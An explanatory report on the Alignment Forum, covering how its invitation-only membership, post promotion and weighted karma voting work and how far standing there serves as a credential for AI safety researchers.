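# Alignment Forum membership, karma and recognition by senior researchers as credentials in AI safety

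## The Alignment Forum and why standing there mattered

The Alignment Forum is a website for research on AI alignment. The team behind LessWrong, a public web forum on rationality and AI, launched it in October 2018 and runs it. Anyone can read it, but only members, whom the administrators invite, can post without review. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Many early AI safety researchers had no academic post and no publications, so peers, funders and employers judged them partly by their standing on the site. They considered whether a researcher was a member, how much karma (points from readers' votes) they had, whether editors or voters had picked out their posts, and whether established researchers replied to or cited their work.

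Alignment research is about getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intended, rather than some proxy for those goals. Few people did it around 2018. The forum's founders estimated 50 to 100, many of them at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) and two university centres, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. That was too few to keep a journal going or fill a degree course, and much of what they wrote would have looked odd at a machine-learning conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and found 9 safety papers among the 2,701 accepted in 2019.

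The gap has never really closed for theory. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in the same count, which runs to 2026, concern agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents from which the forum grew. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) describes plans for a peer-reviewed journal that would start with this kind of work. Such papers need a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because they improve no score on a standard benchmark.

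### From a mailing list to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum descends from a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The group's successor was the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, or Agent Foundations Forum for short. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced it on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, the 2015 post that opened it to a wider public, many of its early users came from the email group or had written on LessWrong.

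*New forum for MIRI research* explains why the new site was separate from LessWrong. Academics whom people had sent to LessWrong wondered why it also carried discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. The new site kept to a short list of mathematical problems, such as how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not yet worked out, or how to build a system that does not resist correction. General advances in machine learning were off-topic unless they bore on one of these problems. One reader found this absurd for a forum about AI and refused to take part. Another commenter replied that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but a report on its performance on standard tasks would not.

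Members joined by invitation from the administrators and could post, comment and "Like" each other's contributions. Everyone else could only read. The administrators planned to open access in tiers, modeled on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. A stranger would sign in with a Facebook account and submit a link to something published elsewhere, which only members and the submitter would see at first. One Like from a member would allow members to reply, and two would make the link public. Someone who had submitted a few links to good work of their own would then be invited to join. This plan already made existing members' approval the way in for newcomers, three years before the Alignment Forum existed.

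Arnold (2018), a developer on the LessWrong team, announced the replacement on 10 July 2018 in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. The old site was awkward to maintain, and its design made it harder to bring in new researchers. It was also tied to one school of thought, and Arnold wanted researchers from different schools to talk to one another. The beta gave members a separate karma total, meant to reflect more closely what technical researchers thought of a contribution. LessWrong would show both scores, next to a Greek omega that marked the forum's content. The first commenter in the stored thread, who was not an approved user, saw the new score as a mark of rank. This person hated the "even more explicit status stratification" and asked the site at least not to show such users their own "lack of worth", but rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a cluster of specialised forums.

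The full launch followed on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described two aims that are in tension, giving established researchers room for high-level discussion among themselves and giving newcomers a place to learn and prove themselves. The new site took over the content of the Agent Foundations Forum, which was to close within weeks, and began publishing introductory series at about a post a day. Habryka advised anyone who wanted to start doing alignment research to comment on the forum's posts on LessWrong.

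### Why a forum, and why a closed one

The founders wrote at the launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they thought a forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review, and could help researchers from many organisations with quite different approaches settle on common standards. Their wider purpose, according to the launch text quoted in EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI, and they judged that an online hub for both top researchers and new ones would be their best contribution.

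This was a bet that discussion after publication could replace review before it, but no body certified the results. Somebody outside the field can look up and cite a journal's decision to accept a paper, whereas readers of a forum have to decide for themselves what its votes, comments and links are worth. MacKinlay and Riedel make much the same complaint about forums and preprint servers in general, which they say usually sacrifice quality certification and institutional legitimacy for speed.

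Membership was closed because the researchers whom the founders hoped to attract wanted it that way. In a 2021 reply under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator recalled that almost all the researchers consulted at the founding said they would not take part in an open online forum, because the quality of nearly all such forums was so low. For them, the administrator wrote, almost all of the site's value came from its being closed. The administrator was defending the policy three years later, and the people consulted were already in the field, but the account fits what Arnold had written in 2018 about needs "best met with a semi-private forum".

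These researchers wanted to limit who could write on the forum, not who could read it. The founders asked the people they had invited to the beta whether the tie to LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The 34 respondents gave a mean of 3.7, and only one answered below 3. The tie also solved a practical problem. The same administrator explained that earlier alignment forums had mostly failed to gather enough regular participants, and that many of the researchers the founders most wanted were already checking LessWrong often.

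### How much of the field's writing it carried

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith et al., 2022) provides the best measure of the forum's place in the field. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected alignment writing from every kind of source they could find and analysed the two largest, the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. They had about three times as many forum posts (2,138) as arXiv papers (707). The combined output of the two sources rose from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022. Most researchers had written fewer than five items. Six had written more than 60 each, and five of them (Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano) wrote regularly on the forum.

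To find subfields, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model to turn each item's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A clustering algorithm then sorted the items into five groups, and the researchers looked at who wrote in each group before naming it. The table gives each group's size and the combined output of its five most prolific authors.

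| Subfield | Items | By the top five authors | Rough share | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | 165 | 25% | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | 383 | 70 | 18% | Alignment Forum |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 163 | 29% | arXiv |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | 75 | 13% | arXiv |

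The shares are approximate because a piece with two of these authors counts twice, and the groups sum to 3,201 items, more than the two sources hold together. This matters little because the difference between the first and last rows is so large. Five people wrote roughly two-fifths of the foundations literature. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the same team's summary for forum readers, called this work critically important but insular and poorly integrated with applied research.

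The forum leaned towards theory, though its first members had wanted machine-learning work almost as often. In the beta survey they rated how often they wanted to see each type of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything). Theory in the style of MIRI scored 4.4, and machine-learning work in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2. A researcher at one of the organisations involved later said the forum leaned this way because many colleagues in machine learning saw no value in taking part and disagreed with the theorists about how to publish and what counts as good work.

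The three-to-one ratio calls for more caution than the split between theory and practice. A forum post can be a few paragraphs by one person, while some of the arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. The inclusion rules also differed. Anything on the forum counted as alignment research unless it announced a meetup, whereas an arXiv paper had to appear in one of several bibliographies, many of them from the same community, or be noticed by the team.

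Kirchner and colleagues also noticed that their arXiv numbers fell sharply after 2019, which made no sense in a growing field. They suspected that their hand-made list had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other AI papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's main AI section, and added 4,621 papers to the published dataset. With those included, arXiv grew as fast as the forum, and the ratio reverses to roughly five papers for every two posts. That figure is probably too high. The classifier scored 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the team chose its cut-off partly by eye. So the forum may not have hosted most alignment writing in 2022. There is better evidence that it hosted most of the theory, since the five groups held up when the team added the new papers.

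Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since. Volunteers have expanded the collection into the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which holds 14,271 documents, but its published description gives no totals by source. Other recent surveys leave out most or all of the forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed work and lists excluding LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation. The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) has nearly 4,000 papers, most of them found through citations, a method that misses blog posts.

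The newer counts show how fast the alternatives to the forum grew. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a wider set of venues and its own definition of safety, found a rise from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The workforce also grew, to about 600 full-time technical staff according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, excluding people who do safety work at organisations without a safety label. Most of the new conference papers come from outside the field's own institutions. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. A researcher who does applied work can now build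 a record without relying on the forum, though this is still hard for a theorist.

### Standing as a credential

In this report, a credential is any mark that lets others judge a researcher without reading the research, such as a doctorate or a paper at a selective conference. People rely on credentials because reading research takes a lot of time. A funder with two hundred applications cannot read every applicant's work, and in alignment the funder may not be able to tell a good argument from a bad one even after reading it.

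How much a mark tells the funder depends on who else has it. Suppose a share *p* of applicants do good work, and that a share *a* of the good researchers and a share *b* of the weak ones hold the mark. The chance that a holder is good is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The first test of any kind of forum standing is whether it separates good work from bad. Suppose one applicant in five is good, and half of the good ones hold a credential. If one in ten of the weak applicants also holds it, a holder has a 56% chance of being good, compared with 20% for a random applicant. If half of the weak applicants hold it, the chance stays at 20% and the credential is useless, however hard people worked to get it.

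The second test is whether a capable outsider can earn the mark. In the example, the half of good researchers who hold it might all have already known a member. The funder could still learn something about the holders from the mark, but could learn nothing about a stranger from its absence, and would never find the good strangers by considering only holders. A mark can pass one test and fail the other. An invitation that goes only to talented friends of the organisers distinguishes good researchers from weak ones but excludes outsiders. A score that anyone can raise by posting every day is open to outsiders but is a poor guide to who is good.

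Habryka's two aims at the launch roughly match these tests, since established researchers wanted a filter and newcomers wanted a chance to prove themselves. The second test is easier to check because people who tried to get in have described what happened to them. The first needs a judgement of quality from outside the forum, but in a field this small the people best placed to give one were often those who had cast the votes.

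## Membership and promotion: who may post and who decides

Members can post directly to the Alignment Forum, and administrators and members can promote LessWrong posts and comments so that they appear on the forum as well. Administrators decide who becomes a member. Anyone who counts a forum post in its author's favour is therefore trusting either the decision to admit the author as a member or the decision to promote the post.

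### From LessWrong to the forum

Suppose that in 2019 a student who knew nobody in the field wrote a post about reward functions. The student would have published it on LessWrong, where anyone could vote and comment immediately. Someone with the right permission might then notice the post, decide that it suited the Alignment Forum and promote it. The student would still own the text and could answer comments on it on the forum. To start a new post or join another discussion there, the student would have to go back to LessWrong and wait for promotion again. If nobody promoted the post, it would stay on LessWrong, and the student would get no explanation.

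Under the July 2018 rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, only an administrator could promote a LessWrong comment to the forum. By the October launch, Habryka said any member could promote any post or comment. In practice, promoting posts was more restricted. In 2019 an administrator listed only eight people who could move a non-member's post to the forum, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and two of the site's developers, Habryka and Ben Pace. Other members could only suggest a post, and one of the eight usually handled the suggestions and made the final decision.

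Comments were easier to promote. Any member could promote one, and the software did so automatically when a member replied on the forum to a comment that was not yet there. The same administrator guessed that most non-members' comments were promoted this way. People reply to comments that are wrong in an interesting way as well as to good ones, so a promotion shows that a member thought the comment worth a reply, but not necessarily that the member endorsed it.

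According to a reply under the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, one promoted item also let a non-member start earning Alignment Forum karma and made their votes count towards the forum's scores. The table shows what each kind of user could do before August 2021.

| | LessWrong user with nothing promoted | Non-member with a promoted piece | Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
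| Reply on the forum to comments on their own piece | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vote towards the forum's scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| Post and comment anywhere on the forum without review | No | No | Yes |
| Promote other people's comments | No | No | Yes |

### The 2019 complaint about haphazard promotion

The administrator gave the list of eight in reply to a complaint from an author who was not a member. The forum carried the author's comparison of decision theories but not three other posts they considered more relevant: one about deliberation, a question about iterative approaches to alignment and a question about coordination on AI projects. The author thought these mattered more because they made new claims or encouraged other people to make them. A visitor to the author's forum profile would see only what other people had happened to promote, and might take it for the author's alignment work.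 The author asked for an explanation of how promotion worked, or more control over it, or else the removal of everything already promoted, so that the profile would stop misleading people.

The author also asked whether every moderator had looked at an unpromoted post and decided against it, or whether they had been busy or put off by the title. The administrator thought the second explanation more likely. Someone else who could promote posts agreed, admitted to doing it "pretty haphazardly", and was not sure they had ever promoted a post they had not known about before it went up.

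When moderators overlook most posts, a reader using the forum to judge who does good work can learn from a post's promotion but almost nothing from its absence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one post in five is good, and moderators promote 80% of the good posts they read and 10% of the weak ones. If they read everything, a promoted post has a 67% chance of being good and an unpromoted one a 5% chance. If they read only three posts in ten, picked at random, a promoted post still has a 67% chance, because reading less cuts good and weak promotions in the same proportion. But an unpromoted post now has a 16% chance, close to the 20% for any post.

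The moderators did not pick posts at random. If they mostly promoted posts they had heard about in advance, authors who knew a moderator had a much better chance than strangers with equally good work, who would have had to rely on luck or on knowing whom to ask.

Asking for promotion helped. In 2021 an administrator advised authors to post on LessWrong, wait a day and then message the team, and promised a clear answer within another 24 hours. Only one or two people a month were doing this, and the administrator could have handled ten times as many. Few people seem to have understood the system well enough to use it. Even someone who had used the forum for a while had not realised that administrators and members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong.

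### How a person became a member

The launch FAQ directed applicants to a form on the site, meant for regular LessWrong contributors who wanted to show their best work and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields. After Peter Hase, a doctoral student in machine learning, complained of getting no reply, an administrator explained in 2021 that the team consulted the forms when it prepared a round of invitations but did not answer them individually. The administrator thought "information submission" would have been a better term than "application". The team almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work that it considered good.

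Habryka had announced a more mechanical route at the launch, in which the site would automatically recommend to the moderators anyone whose writing members often promoted and who had earned a significant amount of karma from them. He gave no thresholds, and someone still had to decide whether to invite the person recommended. Under the plan in the launch FAQ, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI would each supply a moderator with the power to invite, since researchers there knew the field and their own colleagues better than the site's designers did. That is a reasonable way to avoid inviting the wrong people, but it also meant that a junior researcher at one of these organisations would have a colleague who could invite them, while everyone else would use the form.

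An administrator who was about to take over promoting writing and adding members described a transition period in which no one had been actively doing either. A newly approved member asked this administrator why they had got in, because others wanted to know what it took. The administrator had gone through a batch of old applications shortly before a blogging day at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training programme for aspiring researchers, and had approved three or four people. People got in in roughly three ways: they wrote good comments on LessWrong that members then promoted, the administrator recognised their name from alignment work and thought well of them, or they came to an event whose attendees the team thought should be members.

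Membership through promoted comments depended on the quality of a candidate's writing. The administrator expected to read the candidate's comments on forum posts and judge whether they were consistently good enough to promote. Anyone with a LessWrong account could try to qualify this way, but they had to guess at the standard because the administrator found it hard to explain what made a comment helpful or insightful.

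Membership granted on name recognition certifies a researcher's reputation. The administrator also had to think the work was good, so fame alone was not supposed to be enough, but admission depended on what one person had happened to read. This route suited established researchers who had never used the site and did not help unknown ones.

Attending an event mostly shows that a person is known to the programme's organisers. They chose the person, perhaps by a demanding process, but as much for promise as for finished work. This route to membership existed from the beginning. When the beta opened in July 2018, a commenter asked why so many posts had appeared at once, and learned that participants in that summer's MIRI programme had spent the day writing up their ideas and posting them to the forum. The organisers had expected fewer posts, because the previous year's participants had produced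 about two.

The forum showed who was a member but not how they had become one, so a funder could not tell whether a member had earned the invitation with two years of careful comments or got it by attending a particular summer programme.

### The rules of August 2021

The team revised the rules a few months after Hase's complaint. AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at about 50 to 100 and said it would not grow quickly. The launch FAQ had given the same range in 2018 for both the membership and the number of people working in the field. Both were rough guesses, but together they suggest that the founders at first meant to include most of the alignment researchers they knew of. By 2021 that was no longer the aim. The newer FAQ's answer to whether people who worked on alignment professionally should be members was "Maybe but not definitely". The bar was higher than professional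 work, "even if you are doing really great work".

An invitation was likely only once several existing members were excited to see a person's work. Members had to have read the work first, which favoured people who wrote about what members already cared about and posted it where members would see it. The FAQ accordingly advised people to produce a lot of good alignment writing, post it on LessWrong and take part in the discussions there. Requiring several members to agree did protect against one administrator's whim or friendship, which the earlier routes did not.

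The largest change was that, from August 2021, non-members could submit posts and comments on the forum itself. Each submission entered a review queue, and the administrators promised to accept or reject it within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The piece would appear on LessWrong during the review and regardless of the outcome, and there its author could edit it and anyone could respond. The administrators would take the responses into account. If several members were already discussing a piece on LessWrong, for example, it was probably a good fit for the forum.

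The team had been reluctant to build such a queue. When Hase complained, an administrator replied that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff, and that queues cause resentment because authors may spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that nobody will publish it. Trial memberships seemed even worse, because almost everyone the team had consulted expected people to feel disappointed or angry when a trial ended without an invitation. The administrator remembered feeling the same way about internships that did not lead to a job.

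Hase did not find this convincing, arguing that people might complain about getting a single sentence but could hardly be angrier than if they got no reason, provided they knew beforehand what to expect. The one-sentence minimum in the new rules matches this suggestion. Publishing submissions immediately on LessWrong addressed the administrator's own worry, since even rejected authors got readers and comments. A commenter proposed letting members work through the queue themselves, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow do. The administrator wanted the team to run it first to learn what went wrong, and perhaps ask for volunteers after some months.

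The queue made a rejection more informative to a non-member than silence had been, because it meant an administrator had looked at the piece and decided against it. But the team seems to have published no figures on how many submissions it accepted or how often it kept to the three days. Readers of the forum never saw the rejections, so they still could not tell whether an author's missing post had been rejected or never submitted.

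### Curators and authors

The administrators' main argument for such a high bar was that membership is more about curating than about permission to write. Members can put other people's work on the forum, so the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ describes a member as "kind of like a curator", whose taste the other members have to trust. The administrator who replied to Hase compared membership to a seat on a conference committee or the editorship of a journal, which are usually harder to get and awarded less openly. In this comparison, the equivalent of submitting a paper to a journal was posting on LessWrong in the hope of promotion, which was easy to do.

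The administrator added that most people with posts on the forum were not members. The totals in the FAQ support this, since several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by 2021, when there were at most about 100 members. Some of the difference may come from writing the team imported from the older Agent Foundations Forum. Still, not being a member was evidently weak evidence against a researcher, since the forum carried work by many non-members.

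One participant had not thought of curation as something members did, and doubted that they did much of it. This participant had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post, and sometimes used a button to suggest a post to the administrators when they thought it belonged on the forum. The administrator agreed that a few people did almost all of the promoting, but said the team had to be careful with each invitation because any member could promote a lot.

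That is a good reason to be careful about who can promote, but a weaker reason to keep people from posting without review, because a site can grant the two permissions separately. The forum already separated some permissions. A non-member with one promoted comment could vote but not post, and in 2019 only eight people could move other people's posts. The team could have let some authors post freely without letting them promote anything. Whether it should have depends on how much one worries about getting many weak posts. Someone who had helped design the forum also argued that if it opened up and quality then slowly fell, the administrators would have to start shutting people out, which is much harder than letting more people in later.

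The same designer said that nobody had a reliable way to tell who would make a suitable member, so the standard was bound to be opaque and unpredictable. To make up for this, the designers tried to make membership matter as little as possible. The plan was for non-members to post comfortably on LessWrong and for their good work to reach the forum anyway. The designer thought this was plainly not working. One difficulty is that when an organisation admits very few people, and only after several insiders are excited about them, outsiders will see membership as a distinction, whatever its designers intended.

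### The rules in 2026

The published rules have hardly changed since 2021. In August 2026 the forum still displayed the FAQ from August 2021, and its notice to non-members who submit something contains the same promises about three days and one sentence. About a year and a half after publishing the FAQ, the team agreed that it needed updating, but they were replying to a complaint about its reading list.

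The FAQ also mentions an independent board, made up of representatives of major alignment organisations and some independent members, that "oversees major decisions concerning the Forum". It does not name the members or explain which decisions count as major. Invitations seem not to count, since the administrators said in 2021 that the team made those decisions itself and might ask people in the field for references.

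No current membership figure is public. If the number is still between 50 and 100, members would equal at most about a sixth of the roughly 600 full-time technical staff in AI safety in 2025. In 2018, by the founders' estimates, they equaled nearly the whole field. The comparison is loose, because some members have probably left the field and others were never technical staff. Even so, a funder can now infer very little about a researcher from the lack of an invitation, though it might have been informative in 2018.

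The number of posts about AI on LessWrong jumped in April 2022, giving moderators many more to consider for promotion, and some users asked why the team did not move them all to the forum. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) explains that the team declined because the forum was meant for especially good work rather than a complete collection. It was also meant to give authors a version of a post that they could link to professionally without having to account for the odder subjects on LessWrong. This kept promotion selective, but moderators had to read far more than before to avoid missing a larger share of the good posts.

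Some users thought the forum had become too selective to be useful, and one argued that the threshold for submitting was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum. An administrator was not very attached to the arrangement either. The forum dated from a time when practically everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, the long series of rationality essays on which LessWrong was founded, and the team had never intended it as the central place for all alignment discussion. The administrator considered renaming it, starting a broader forum, or closing it and leaving others to fill the gap. On another occasion, a user proposed an AI-only version of LessWrong where anyone could post, and was told that something like it might make sense one day.

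None of this had happened by December 2025, when Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, still listed the Alignment Forum among its projects. By then it was harder to get a post onto LessWrong. The amount of new content there had more than tripled in a year, much of it written by language models in breach of the site's policy, and moderators were rejecting large numbers of posts. They had rebuilt their tools to get through the backlog about 40% faster. The FAQ promises that every submission will appear on LessWrong whatever the forum decides. That is probably out of date, at least for newcomers, because a moderator now has to accept their post for LessWrong before anyone considers it for the forum.

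## How karma is counted

Every LessWrong user can vote on a post, whether or not anyone promotes it to the Alignment Forum. A reader clicks once for a normal vote, up or down, or holds the button for a strong vote, which is worth more points for all but the newest users. LessWrong's FAQ asks people to vote a post up if they want to see more like it and down if they want to see less, which is a looser standard than whether the research is sound.

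A post's karma is the sum of its votes, and the weight of each vote depends on the voter's own karma:

*K* = Σ *dᵢ* · *w*(*kᵢ*, *tᵢ*).

Here *dᵢ* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, *kᵢ* is the voter's karma, *tᵢ* is the type of vote (normal or strong), and *w* is the number of points such a vote is worth. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, excluding their own votes. The table gives the main steps in the weights, and a LessWrong reference page by jimrandomh and other contributors has the full list.

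| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The site's code sets the weights in force, and the published list could lag behind it. The team has changed the numbers before. In 2018, when it tested strong votes, a normal vote could be worth up to 3 points, and the present maximum of 2 dates from February 2020. A user who linked to the relevant file, voteTypes.ts, in a discussion on LessWrong was not sure that it still governed votes. The list does match what people see on a sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which has long run on LessWrong's software. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, reported casting normal votes worth 2 points and strong votes worth 6 there, which are the values in the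 table for someone with a little over 1,000 karma.

Twelve new users who each cast a normal upvote add 12 points to a post, while two users with 10,000 karma who each cast a strong upvote add 18. Those two would add only 4 with normal upvotes, so a post's score depends on how readily voters use strong votes as well as on how much karma they have.

Hovering over a score shows the number of votes, so a reader can see that one post's 12 points came from twelve people and another's 18 came from two. The display doesn't separate upvotes from downvotes, so five points from five votes might mean that five newcomers mildly liked a post, or that one veteran strongly upvoted it and four newcomers voted it down. In the discussion under LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a team member said they had briefly tried displaying each type of vote and had a bad experience whenever they saw downvotes.

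### Alignment Forum karma

A post on the Alignment Forum has two scores. Its LessWrong karma includes everyone's votes, while its Alignment Forum karma includes only the votes of members and of non-members who have had something promoted, even if they vote on the post's LessWrong copy. LessWrong displays both scores, and the forum displays only its own. Users also have two totals, and the main one on LessWrong combines karma from both sites.

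Suppose an Alignment Forum post gets 60 normal upvotes from LessWrong users who have less than 1,000 karma and no vote on the forum, and 4 normal upvotes from members whose votes count for 2 points on both sites. Its LessWrong karma is 68 and its Alignment Forum karma is 8. If one of the four members casts a strong vote worth 6 points instead, the LessWrong score rises by about 6% and the Alignment Forum score by 50%. The Alignment Forum score is closer to what researchers think, as the founders intended, but with so few voters it depends heavily on who happened to read the post and whether they cast strong votes.

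The forum's FAQs do not list separate weights for these votes. According to a reply under the AI Alignment Forum's launch FAQ, people with promoted work vote "with [their] AF karma", which suggests that the weight depends on the voter's forum total. If so, someone with 20,000 LessWrong karma from essays on other subjects would start on the forum with the weakest possible vote. This would make Alignment Forum karma a better guide to alignment research than LessWrong karma, whose vote weights do not depend on which subjects the voter knows.

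Some non-members may have got their vote only because a member replied to disagree with them, since a reply was enough to promote a comment. It was also hard to tell how many people had voted on the forum, because it displayed LessWrong's vote count, according to *Vote counting bug*, a report by someone with a recent forum post. Dividing the forum's score by that count would have given a meaningless average.

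### Readership, growth and activity

Even if every voter judged well, karma would depend on how many people read a post. Suppose 2,000 people read an essay on AI policy and 4% of them give it a normal upvote worth 1 point, while 150 people read a proof in decision theory and 30% do. The essay gets 80 points and the proof gets 45, although the proof impressed a far larger share of its readers. Technical subjects lose points this way, and long posts probably do too, because fewer people finish them. The three posts that the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ named among its top-voted fit this pattern, since none of them reports an experiment or proves a theorem. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario of how AI could go wrong, *Are we in an AI overhang?* argues that much larger models might arrive soon, and *Embedded Agents* begins an illustrated introduction to MIRI's research.

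Some voters try to correct for readership by voting to move a score toward the total they think is deserved. One participant in the 2018 discussion gave the example of two comments that both deserved about 10 points, one with 10 and the other with 18. This person might strongly downvote the second and leave the first alone. Another participant objected that people should vote on the comment and not its current score, since otherwise the result depends on the order in which they vote. The reply was that when people ignore the total, a moderately good post with many readers looks the same as an excellent one with few. The objector eventually agreed. But some people vote one way and some the other, so 40 points does not represent a fixed amount of approval.

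Scores also drift upwards over time, because the site gains voters as it grows and the votes of those who stay gain weight. Someone with 900 karma adds 1 point with a normal vote and 5 with a strong one. At 10,000 karma, those votes are worth 2 and 9 points. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting the karma system*, complained of this inflation on the EA Forum but conceded that the growth in users makes it hard to measure. A funder who compares a post from 2019 with one from 2023 by karma alone will probably underrate the older one.

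A person's total karma is a worse guide than the score of a single post, because it also rewards activity. The LessWrong team called this "grinding" karma. People are more hesitant to downvote than to upvote, perhaps two or three times as hesitant by one team member's estimate, so a stream of unremarkable comments earns a positive total. The team considered doubling or tripling the effect of a downvote on the recipient's total. One commenter, who had almost not opened an account because the site felt cold, replied that this would drive newcomers away. The team member also discussed letting karma decay, so that a user's total would eventually depend on how fast they earned points rather than how long they had been around. Longtime users had a further advantage because they kept their points from the old LessWrong, where the same text earned ten times as many points as a post as it did as a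 comment.

A user can build a high karma total by writing many comments. In 2022, MichaelStJules, who had written the fifth-most comments on the EA Forum, thought their karma ranking was so high mainly because many of those comments had received one or two normal upvotes. They suggested basing a voter's weight partly on the average value of the votes their work receives. Another user, Charles He, feared that people would then take fewer risks or write only for effect.

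### Early votes and Gwern's anchoring experiment

Early votes matter more than late ones because they affect who sees a post. LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts by age and karma, using a formula borrowed from the technology news site Hacker News. A post that gains points quickly stays near the top for longer, where more people can vote for it. Each post also starts with a strong upvote from its author, unless the author switches this off. A post by an author with 10,000 karma therefore starts at 9 points, while a newcomer's starts at 1.

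MichaelStJules pointed out that one user with a fair amount of karma could push a new post off the front page with a strong downvote. Habryka, who had looked at LessWrong's traffic, replied that this was rarely a problem there. He said that many of the most active voters used a page listing every post, and that a negative score tended to attract slightly more attention than a low positive one. MichaelStJules noted that this still left posts with low positive scores. A strong downvote could easily leave a post with such a score if its author's own vote or a few early readers had given it some points.

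A high score makes a post easier to find and may also make readers like it more. *Social Influence Bias*, a large randomised experiment on a social news site, tested this by manipulating early ratings. A positive initial rating made users 32% more likely to rate an item positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. When the initial rating was negative, users corrected it. The site's users may have been less careful readers than LessWrong's.

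In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern looked for a similar effect on LessWrong in 2012. A user had noticed that the first comment on many high-scoring articles began with the word "upvoted". These comments might have attracted votes, or good articles might have attracted both the comments and the votes. To find out which, Gwern opened a second account and flipped a coin after publishing each article. On heads, Gwern used the account to comment "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "very interesting", and on tails, "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not very interesting". Gwern did not vote on the article from this account. Gwern also recruited other frequent authors to do the same with their articles, and recorded each article's karma after 30 days.

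Gwern had planned to continue for a year but had lost interest by September, after 17 articles. The eight that got a positive comment averaged 44 points, and the nine that got a negative one averaged 21. One article in the first group had 120 points, and without it that group's average drops to 33. A test that makes no assumption about the shape of the data gave a p-value of 0.11, or 0.20 without that article. If the comments had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine, or one in five without that article.

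Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, which treats karma as a count of independent events. This model made the effect look overwhelming, but it greatly understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the variance between articles equals their average score. Among the nine articles with negative comments, the variance was more than six times the average. Gwern saw the results as some evidence for an effect, but warned that there was little data, that it was clearly not normally distributed, and that a 10-point difference would hardly matter in practice.

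The negative comments also probably reached fewer people than the positive ones. Readers voted them down to about −6 on average and left the positive ones near zero, and the site hid comments with low scores. The experiment took place six years before the site introduced strong votes, so it can't show what happens when a well-known researcher adds 9 points in the first hour. The larger study is better evidence that early approval leads to more approval, and Gwern's results at most suggest that LessWrong readers are susceptible to the same effect.

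### Weighted votes and the charge of groupthink

According to LessWrong's FAQ, the weights are meant to give people who have earned the community's respect more influence than new sign-ups. One user recalled that the team also wanted to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. In the 2018 discussion, a team member said that the first version of LessWrong had declined largely because experienced users drifted away, and that they left faster as the quality fell. Keeping the best contributors was therefore a priority, and the weights let them keep shaping what everyone saw.

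Most of the published argument about whether weighted voting works comes from the EA Forum. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same weights as LessWrong, although the forum has begun moving to a new codebase. Its readers and subjects are different, so what happens there is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

Howard objected there that popular opinions earn karma, karma increases voting power, and the extra power makes those opinions more popular still. A commenter, Knight Lee, gave the example of two factions of 67 and 33 people who each upvote only their own side. With equal votes, the larger faction's comments score about twice as high. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, they would soon score four times as high, then eight times, then sixteen.

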